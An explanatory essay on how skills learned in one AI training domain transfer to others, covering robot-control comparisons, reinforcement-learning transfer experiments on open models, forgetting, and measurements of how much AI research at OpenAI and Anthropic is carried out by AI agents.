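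Many others had similar success. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes how the same model deciphered German radio messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps another such list online, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers had already been developing AI specifically for breaking ciphers, but dozens of new solutions followed the public release of more capable general-purpose models. Some people used Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's.

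Breaking a cipher draws on skills that developers do train, such as programming, knowledge of languages and reading images, so the transfer may have been between similar tasks. It is still valuable, because deciphering old letters earns too little to pay for a large specialised model, and historians have to rely on skills that developers paid to train for other customers.

The successes also come from problems that suit current models. The historian Breen (2026) argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that current models do best when experts have already identified a problem, the data is digital and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. A wrong solution to a cipher usually produces nonsense, and a computer can check a formal proof. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little related material exists to help a model decode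 them.

### Where specialised data still matters

Much valuable work depends on data that ordinary text and images do not contain. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict those shapes using about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. A language model trained on every published paper about a protein might still lack the positions of its atoms. Self-driving car companies such as Waymo train their models on recordings from their own vehicles' sensors. These models must also react within a fraction of a second on a computer in the car, so a large general-purpose model might be too slow even if it judged the traffic perfectly.

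These fields show that specialised data is valuable, but they don't show that skills learned from it would fail to transfer. A general-purpose model trained on the same protein structures or driving records might match the specialised system and also improve at something else.

Robot control has the same shortage of data. The internet has plenty of text and video, but very few recordings that pair what a robot saw with the commands that moved it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys 21 systems or groups of methods to see what carries over from one robot to another. Goals, plans and object recognition transfer fairly well, but engineers must usually adjust how a new robot carries out commands, makes contact with objects and controls its grip. For example, a robot hand with a different number of fingers may need to lift a cup differently.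 None of the 21 focused mainly on stopping safely or recovering after a failure.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare general-purpose and specialised models directly in *OmniAct*. OmniAct is a small model, with 400 million parameters, that controls robot arms. The researchers trained it on about a million simulated movements by some 800,000 different computer-generated arms. They then tested several models on simulated arms and scenes that were not in OmniAct's training data. The tasks in this comparison were picking up objects, moving them to a new place, and opening things such as drawers, with a limit of 500 steps.

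| Model | Preparation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Movements of about 800,000 simulated arms | 64.7% |
| UMI, with all camera views | The same movements, but no description of each arm's joints | 60.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 41.1% |
| π₀.₅ | Robot training, adapted to one type of real arm | 10.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | Robot training, adapted to one type of real arm | 8.0% |

The specialised model won clearly, and most of its advantage seems to come from the data, because another model given the same recordings did nearly as well. But GPT-6 Astra, the model that deciphered the Napoleonic letter, easily beat two robot models that had learned mainly on a different arm. Its success rate rose to 54.8% when it was allowed twice as many steps, because it kept trying new approaches after failures. Astra's results are less certain than OmniAct's, with a standard error of about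 six points, because the researchers could afford far fewer attempts with it.

### Training one model on many robot bodies

OmniAct is specialised for handling objects, but it can work with different robot bodies. For each arm, it receives a description of where the joints are and how they move, from the same viewpoint as the camera images. This lets the model relate the arm's reach to the objects in front of it.

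OmniAct performed better when it was trained on more simulated bodies. Across six kinds of task, it succeeded in 63.0% of attempts when trained on all of the bodies, 56.5% with half of them, and 36.2% with an eighth. Fewer bodies also meant fewer recorded movements, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from reduced variety and how much from having less data.

The skill also carried over to real robots that OmniAct had not trained on. On the Franka Panda, a common research arm, OmniAct completed 14 of 20 attempts to move an object, as many as MolmoAct2, which had trained on that arm, and one fewer than the best model. On the OpenYAM, a less typical arm, OmniAct completed 13 of 20, while a version of MolmoAct2 trained for that type of arm completed seven. UMI, which had the same recordings as OmniAct but no description of the joints, completed 11 on the Franka and none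 on the OpenYAM. The recordings alone were enough for a typical arm, but the model apparently also needed the joint description to control an unusual one. With 20 attempts per robot, only the larger differences are informative.

Earlier projects had far fewer robot bodies to learn from. The Open X-Embodiment collection gathered over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains that mixing robots makes learning harder because a model must predict very different commands for each machine. Later results suggest that developers can manage this problem. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) reports that a single model trained on several tasks and bodies showed no "obvious interference" between them, and describes adapting a model to three quite different robots.

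Another approach is to convert the data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, converted recordings from one robot arm into equivalent movements for 16 other simulated bodies. They also transferred skills in both directions between two real robots with the same arm but different hands. They report an average "transfer ratio" of 82.4% over six tasks, although this is their own measure and not the compute-matched ratio defined earlier.

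Most of this transfer is between robot bodies within one domain. It could speed up progress in robotics by letting each robot learn from the others' experience, but it is not evidence that learning to move objects makes a model better at law or mathematics.

### A fair comparison

These contests are hard to interpret, mainly because the general-purpose model usually had much more compute. GPT-4 probably had about 85 times as much as BloombergGPT, and o3 had significantly more than o1. The winners were often newer as well, so their developers may have had better training methods. Access to data can instead favour the specialised model, as it did when GPT-6 Astra competed with OmniAct.

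A fairer version of OpenAI's programming experiment would start with two copies of o1 and give both the same amount of extra reinforcement learning. One would train only on contest problems, and the other on a broad mixture that included some of them. Both would then be tested on problems written after their training ended, with the same number of attempts and the same procedure for choosing answers. If the second copy scored nearly as well as the first, practice in other domains must have been a good substitute for practice in programming. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the gap shrinks as compute grows.

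That experiment would measure transfer, but a developer deciding what to build faces a different choice. Suppose it wants to serve 20 domains and could train a specialised model for each at $10 million. For the same $200 million, it could train one general-purpose model with 20 times the compute of any single specialist. Comparing that model with one specialist would be an unfair scientific test because of the difference in compute, but the developer would still get the benefit of the extra compute.

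If skills neither helped nor interfered with one another, the general-purpose model would roughly match the 20 specialists, because each domain would still get $10 million worth of training. Any net positive transfer would put it ahead. But a large model usually costs more to run, so a company that only needs to sort millions of headlines a day might prefer a small specialised model, especially since one such model scored nine points higher than GPT-4 on that task.

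## What training in one domain does to the others

Researchers can run cleaner tests of transfer on small models whose weights anyone can download. They train a model by reinforcement learning in one domain and compare its scores in other domains before and after. Most of these experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, and many train on mathematics because a program can check the answers.

### Training only on mathematics

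In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. They fine-tuned the other to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, using only those with correct answers.

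| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

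Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the score in every row. Imitation taught the model almost as much mathematics, but made it worse at coding and more than halved its average on the tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 reasoning models that other groups had released.

The gain in planning is probably exaggerated. Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on the other reasoning tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The result for reinforcement learning was about 80%, mostly because of the planning test, on which the untrained model scored only 10.7%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model on that test, which would reduce the 80% to about 14%. The untrained model may have been fairly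 good at planning but written its answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

Cheng and colleagues then used 48,000 problems from the earlier study to train two models by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 28.8 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
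| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of the changes were tiny. One reason may be that Gemma learned little mathematics, gaining two points on average while Qwen gained 12. Google had also already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas Qwen was a base model and could gain more from learning how to present an answer. Even so, Gemma's scores for tool use and common sense about time each changed by more than eight points, so training can affect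 other domains more than the one it targets.

These side effects were also harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well, but the coding and planning scores less reliably.

### Four domains compared

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). The logic problems concern islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the puzzles come in 36 types. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

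| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

All four kinds of training raised the mathematics score by roughly 20 points, but logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with training on the same kind of problem. The transfer ratio was 0.94 from logic to mathematics and 0.12 from mathematics to logic. These ratios are approximate because the runs used the same number of problems but not necessarily the same compute. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics but fewer logic problems and puzzles, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning brings out the model's mathematical knowledge. They did not test this by changing the pretraining data.

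The scores also depend on how the researchers ran the test. The copy trained on mathematics scored 66% during training and 83% in a separate evaluation afterwards. That difference is nearly as large as the gain in mathematics from training on puzzles.

### Puzzles and games

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and gave it extra training on four kinds of grid puzzle but no mathematics. They then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

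The original model solved 16% of the problems, and 23% after it had learned to imitate puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised this to 29%. In an alternative run, the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions that the model would previously have been unlikely to write, and that version solved 36%.

Each percentage point is one problem, so some of the bonus's apparent benefit may be luck. On two other sets of hard mathematics problems, the version with the bonus beat the imitation stage by only three and six points. The imitation stage also makes the result harder to interpret, because DeepSeek had trained its reasoning models heavily on mathematics, and even their puzzle solutions may have passed on mathematical habits.

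In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on mathematics and coding, the more usual domains. They used the same learning algorithm to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 text-based game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. Before this training, the model got 56.0% right. The copy trained on code got 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%.

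Training on games beat training on mathematics by too much for the choice of test questions to explain, but each domain had only one training run. Eight of the 31 types of test problem were games, although game training also helped on the other 23. When the researchers lowered the limit on answer length to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the copy trained on mathematics did best instead.

Game training made no clear difference to more demanding work. Accuracy on mathematics contests went from 78.6% to 78.4%. The success rate at repairing real software fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one test and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, and both changes could be due to chance.

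### Why the scores rise

Some of the improvement is *format learning*, in which the model learns to present answers in a form the test can score. Yang and colleagues' science test offers four choices per question, so guessing should score 25%. Their untrained model scored about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a readable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 20%, which is still worse than guessing, so the gain is weak evidence of better scientific reasoning. The conversation test has a similar problem. It compares an answer's wording with a reference, so a model that understands the text but rambles will score badly. Learning to answer briefly could explain much of Qwen's jump from 11.8% to 53.6% after training only on mathematics.

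Training may also change how long a model reasons. In the puzzle experiment, imitation increased the average number of distinct reasoning steps in a mathematics solution from 2.8 to 19.6. Reinforcement learning then increased the longest unbroken run of calculating and checking from 3.2 steps to 6.6. The version with the bonus had shorter runs but solved more problems. Maniparambil and colleagues think it did better because it kept guessing and backtracking, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made 70% to 80% less common.

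The model trained on games did better with shorter answers. Its average answer length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 23% to 7%. Finishing more answers could explain its whole gain over the untrained model, but it does not explain why games helped more than code, because training on code also reduced the number of unfinished answers.

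A further possibility is that training makes better use of skills the model already has. Cheng and colleagues treat solving a problem as two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out:

chance of success = sum over strategies of (chance of choosing it × chance that it works)

Suppose a model tries algebra 80% of the time and checks cases one by one 20% of the time. On planning problems, algebra works 10% of the time and checking cases works 60% of the time, so the model's success rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Training on mathematics then leads it to check cases 60% of the time, which raises its success rate in planning to 40%. In another domain, where algebra works 60% of the time and checking cases only 10%, the same change lowers its success rate from 50% to 30%. Both changes come from how often the model uses each strategy, not from learning a new strategy or improving an old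 one. A model that already preferred checking cases would change less, which could explain some of the differences between Qwen and Gemma.

Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after Qwen's mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the solutions after training used a strategy that did not appear in the model's 16 attempts at the same question before the training. Those strategies may have been new to the model or just rare.

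Giving the model many more attempts helps to distinguish these cases. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A skill that works on average once in 100 attempts will almost certainly show up at least once in 1,024. If training only makes existing skills more frequent, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one when both get that many attempts.

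| Test | Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics contest | 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% |
| | 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet, a reasoning task | 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On the mathematics contest, the untrained model caught up with the trained one and passed it, but only by two problems out of 30. This suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to use skills it already had. On BoxNet, the trained model stayed well ahead and solved about as many problems in 64 attempts as the untrained model did in 1,024. That is the best sign of a new skill in these experiments, but it is not conclusive. The untrained model might already have had a strategy that worked once in 100,000 attempts, which would probably not appear in 1,024, and training might only have made it common enough to see.

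The four-domain experiment also suggests that most transfer draws on skills the model already had. Training on logic raised the model's logic score from 21% to 98% and its mathematics score by 24 points, but its puzzle score by only three points. If the model had acquired a general ability to reason, its puzzle score should have risen substantially too. The gain in mathematics makes sense if pretraining had already taught the model a lot of mathematics that it was failing to use.

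### Forgetting

Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another, which researchers call *forgetting*. All of a model's skills depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one task may disrupt another. Reinforcement learning tends to do less damage than imitation because it strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes, while imitation makes the model reproduce another model's answers even when its own would have been just as good. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did.

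Some apparent forgetting comes from how the test is run. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen by imitation, its score on one science test fell from 42.2% to zero, but its score on a graduate-level science test rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, so it can hardly have forgotten all its science. The first test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the second allowed 32,768. A model that had learned to reason at length may often have reached the lower limit before answering.

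In other cases, training makes an existing ability harder to use. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 false mathematical statements, each paired with a counterexample. The share of true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, and the model invented counterexamples to them. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, it still recognised 21%, down from 36%. Reinforcement learning, also only on false statements, then raised the first measure to 65% when it rewarded the model simply for an example that made the statement's conclusion false. The measure rose only to 34% when the reward also gave partial credit for meeting some of the statement's conditions.

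The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% in science after training on science alone, but further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When trained on mathematics first and then science, the model scored 40.8% in science and also did better in mathematics (83.3% compared with 77.8%).

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
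|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

A developer can therefore avoid much of the forgetting by mixing domains during training. This is harder when a new domain becomes important after the main training run, because the developer must either train on some of the old material again or risk the model forgetting it.

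### What purchases of training environments reveal

Developers spend heavily on reinforcement-learning environments for particular kinds of work. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that such spending reveals weak transfer. He reasoned that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, without a special course for every program, it would make little sense to pay for environments that teach them to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. A developer that expected to automate AI research soon would also have little reason to teach its models to make a consultant's slides, since AI researchers don't need that skill.

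Patel accepted that, for common tools such as web browsers, teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having the model learn it again for every customer. But he argued that most jobs also require skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a certain type of cell in slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way, and that no developer could build a training environment for every task of that kind.

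The purchases suggest that developers expect transfer to be incomplete, but they do not show how weak it is. Suppose that full competence with spreadsheets would be worth $50 million to a developer, and that training in other domains already provides 80% of that value. The remaining 20% would be worth $10 million, so an environment that supplied it for $1 million would be a bargain. Developers would buy many such environments even if most of each skill came from transfer.

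They may also be buying variety. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agreed that skills learned through reinforcement learning generalised poorly, but blamed the narrow range of training tasks. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each job. GPT-3 trained on so much varied text that it could do many new jobs after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expected the same change in reinforcement learning once developers trained models in thousands of different environments. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it would profit if developers agreed.

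"The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" estimates that a person would need about six years of continuous work to solve the 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. It estimates that reinforcement learning on the scale of a leading model's pretraining would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years. To supply enough tasks, it proposes asking models to recreate existing software, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. It expresses doubt that this alone would teach management or planning outside software.

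Small experiments give the variety argument some support. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reported that game-playing systems can overfit even very large training sets, doing well on them but poorly on anything new. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen improved at programming contests, as expected. Its score on the 2024 mathematics contest also rose from 33.1% to 46.2%, and its planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%. But its scores for tool use and following instructions fell slightly further, and the experiment covered only two domains, not thousands of environments.

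A better test would keep the total amount of training fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure performance on kinds of task that none of the environments included. If Barnett and colleagues are right, scores on these unfamiliar tasks should rise with the number of environments. If Patel's argument is right, scores should stay low until developers train on those tasks directly.

### Evidence from larger models

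The strongest models differ from the ones in these experiments in ways that could make transfer either wider or narrower. Pretraining gives them more knowledge, so reinforcement learning has more to bring out. But they can already present an answer and finish within the limit, so they cannot gain much from learning to do so. Their developers also use far more reinforcement learning, which might teach skills that do not appear in a few hundred steps. In an interview with the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Ross Taylor said most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek-R1 had used too little compute to show what matters. Taylor also thought people were building too many puzzles and games and should think more about which new abilities they wanted to produce.

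In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of two sizes to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, then tested them on three sets of questions that included science and other subjects. The trained model with seven billion parameters averaged 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for Qwen's ordinary version of that size. With 32 billion parameters, the averages were 62.0% and 51.8%, so the advantage was slightly larger for the larger model. But the ordinary versions were not the exact models that the training started from, and part of the benefit came from using a code tool.

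Outsiders have only indirect evidence about transfer in the leading models. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the large rise in overall capability from GPT-4o to o3 came from later training. That would be strong evidence of transfer if OpenAI trained o3 in only a few domains, but it has not disclosed all the domains it used.

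SemiAnalysis notes that o1 improved most in domains where a program can check the answers, as one would expect if the benefits of training stayed close to the training tasks. But it also reports that o3 could work out where a photograph had been taken, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. The model did this by zooming in, reasoning about what it saw and running calculations. Each of those skills is useful for other tasks, so o3 may have combined familiar skills in a new way.

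The forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but both regard this kind of transfer as an important test. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they discuss whether a model trained on games, code and simulations could handle messier tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan said that significant transfer of this kind would count against his view that the need for real-world experience limits the pace of AI. He also stressed that mistakes do more harm in some domains than in others. A model can easily retry a failed puzzle, but a customer may have to pay for the wrong flight.

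Cotra pointed out that outsiders cannot measure this transfer properly without knowing what a model trained on. A developer could measure it by leaving one domain out of an otherwise normal training run and then testing the model in that domain. The developer would have to either choose a domain its customers did not need or pay for a second run.

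## Transfer to AI research itself

A leading developer is unlikely to leave AI research out of a training run to test whether other training transfers to it, because AI research is where the developer most wants improvement. Transfer also matters most there, because a model that is better at AI research helps build a successor that may be better at everything.

Training in one domain can therefore improve performance in another indirectly. Suppose that training on code does nothing for a model's legal ability (a transfer ratio of zero) but makes the model much more useful to the engineers building its successor. If the successor arrives six months early, its improvement in law also arrives six months early. Progress could speed up in every domain even if direct transfer between most of them is weak, as long as transfer to AI research is strong. How sharply it speeds up depends on assumptions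 about growth that are part of the theory of takeoff.

### The parts of AI research

Research involves several kinds of work, and a model may be good at only some of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the work into six phases that Epoch AI proposed: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The table uses a similar division. The second and third columns are rough judgements based on what each kind of work involves.

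| Part of research | Closest skill that developers already train | When a mistake shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | None is very close | Months later, if ever |
| Writing code for experiments | Coding | Within minutes, if there are good tests |
| Running and monitoring experiments | Using a computer and reading error logs | Within hours or days |
| Interpreting results | Mathematics, in part | When someone repeats or extends the experiment |
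| Building systems that serve models to users | Coding | Often only under real traffic |

Coding is the closest match for two of the five rows. Mathematics helps with interpretation, such as working out whether a result could be due to chance. But a proof is either valid or not, while a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Choosing questions is furthest from what developers can train with automatic checks, because nobody knows the right answer when the choice is made.

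CORE-Bench covers part of the middle of the table. It tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. The original researchers had already chosen the question and written the code, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do either.

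AI's uneven ability across tasks limits how much it speeds up research overall. A ten-week project might involve two weeks of choosing the question, four of writing code, two of monitoring experiments and two of interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and monitoring ten times faster, those six weeks shrink to 0.6, and the project takes 4.6 weeks, a little less than half the original time. Even instant coding and monitoring would leave four weeks of work. OpenAI says that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its own researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

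### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI has published figures for how often its agents succeed at the work its researchers give them, and the September report describes the method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, based on evidence in researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

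Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to step in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November, with an updated method and a stricter measure that counts only tasks the agent completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

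| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may not explain the entire rise. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose agents always complete 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring made up 5% of tasks in March and 43% in October, with coding making up the rest, the overall rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew noticeably between January and August.

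Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The agents may have completed some of the other 75% with human help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in describing them as failures.

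The low figure is surprising at first, since coding is the domain in which developers can most easily train models. Serving code may be harder because it has to run fast on particular chips and fit into a large body of internal software. That takes knowledge beyond ordinary programming, much of it specific to the company. Monitoring a run may be easier because it mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong. The tasks behind the two figures are not matched for length or difficulty, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. They do show that a high score on a coding benchmark is a poor guide to how much of a developer's own coding a model can take over.

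These data contain little about choosing what to work on. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. The September method would also tend to miss planning, because OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, and plans often have them.

Interviews in the November report offer a little more evidence. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

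None of these figures separates transfer from direct training. OpenAI has a strong incentive to train its agents on the kind of work its own researchers do, and it has many examples of that work. The agents may monitor training runs well because they learned to program, or because they practised monitoring them.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of its whole research and development effort AI carries out, rather than how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

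The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. "Leading" is AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a broad instruction and people supervise. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level. The final index weights tasks by the human working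 time they represent.

Using a model to judge how much its own model family contributes is an obvious weakness. The sources may also bias the result, because agents' work leaves a detailed written record, whereas a researcher may choose the next experiment on a walk and write down only the decision. The index would then understate the part of research where people contribute most.

The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale's thresholds are, and it does not necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in six months. Over 90% of the work was already at the level of "collaboration" or above in August, and none was fully autonomous. When so much work is just below a threshold, a moderate improvement can move a lot of it above.

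OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% therefore measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it could rise to 100% while people kept all the hardest work. Anthropic's figure includes the work that nobody delegates, so it is more informative about how far AI's skills extend across research, though less so about how well the work turned out.

Anthropic has also tested research judgment more directly, by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. By this measure, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is some evidence that judgment improves along with more easily tested skills. But choosing the next step in a project already under way is easier than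 choosing the project, and people may do worse than usual at moments selected for their difficulty.

The most direct outside evidence about results comes from METR, whose researchers spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But they had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also doesn't show whether models are improving as quickly at research with less clearly defined goals.

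### Task length in different domains

METR compares domains using a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first estimated it on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, and found that it had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019.

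METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the comparison to other benchmarks. Horizons for science questions and mathematics contests were roughly similar to those for software, but they were up to about 100 times shorter for operating ordinary computer programs through the screen. A model that could handle a 90-minute programming task might therefore fail at a web browser task that takes a person a couple of minutes. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People got about 73% of its tasks right, with a median time of under two minutes, when the best AI systems managed little more than 40%. But AI could find information in long texts that would take most people days to read.

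In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, but it also finds similar exponential growth in other domains. Weakness in one domain may therefore be more a delay than a permanent barrier. If one domain's horizon is 100 times shorter than another's and both double every four months, the shorter one needs 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years, to reach the other's present level.

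Time horizons have grown faster since the original estimate. METR revised its software and research benchmark in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the available compute that developers could no longer scale it up quickly.

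METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its benchmark tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Even a very long horizon would not mean that a model could replace a researcher for that length of time. METR compares models to a new hire or an outside contractor, who knows the trade but not the company. An experienced employee can do far more in eight hours because they know which experiments have failed and whom to ask. In Becker's terms, the benchmark mostly measures general skill, while the jobs also require specific skill. The scale is also hard to extend to choosing research questions, because that task has no standard completion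 time and no agreed way to grade the answer.

### Patel and Erdil

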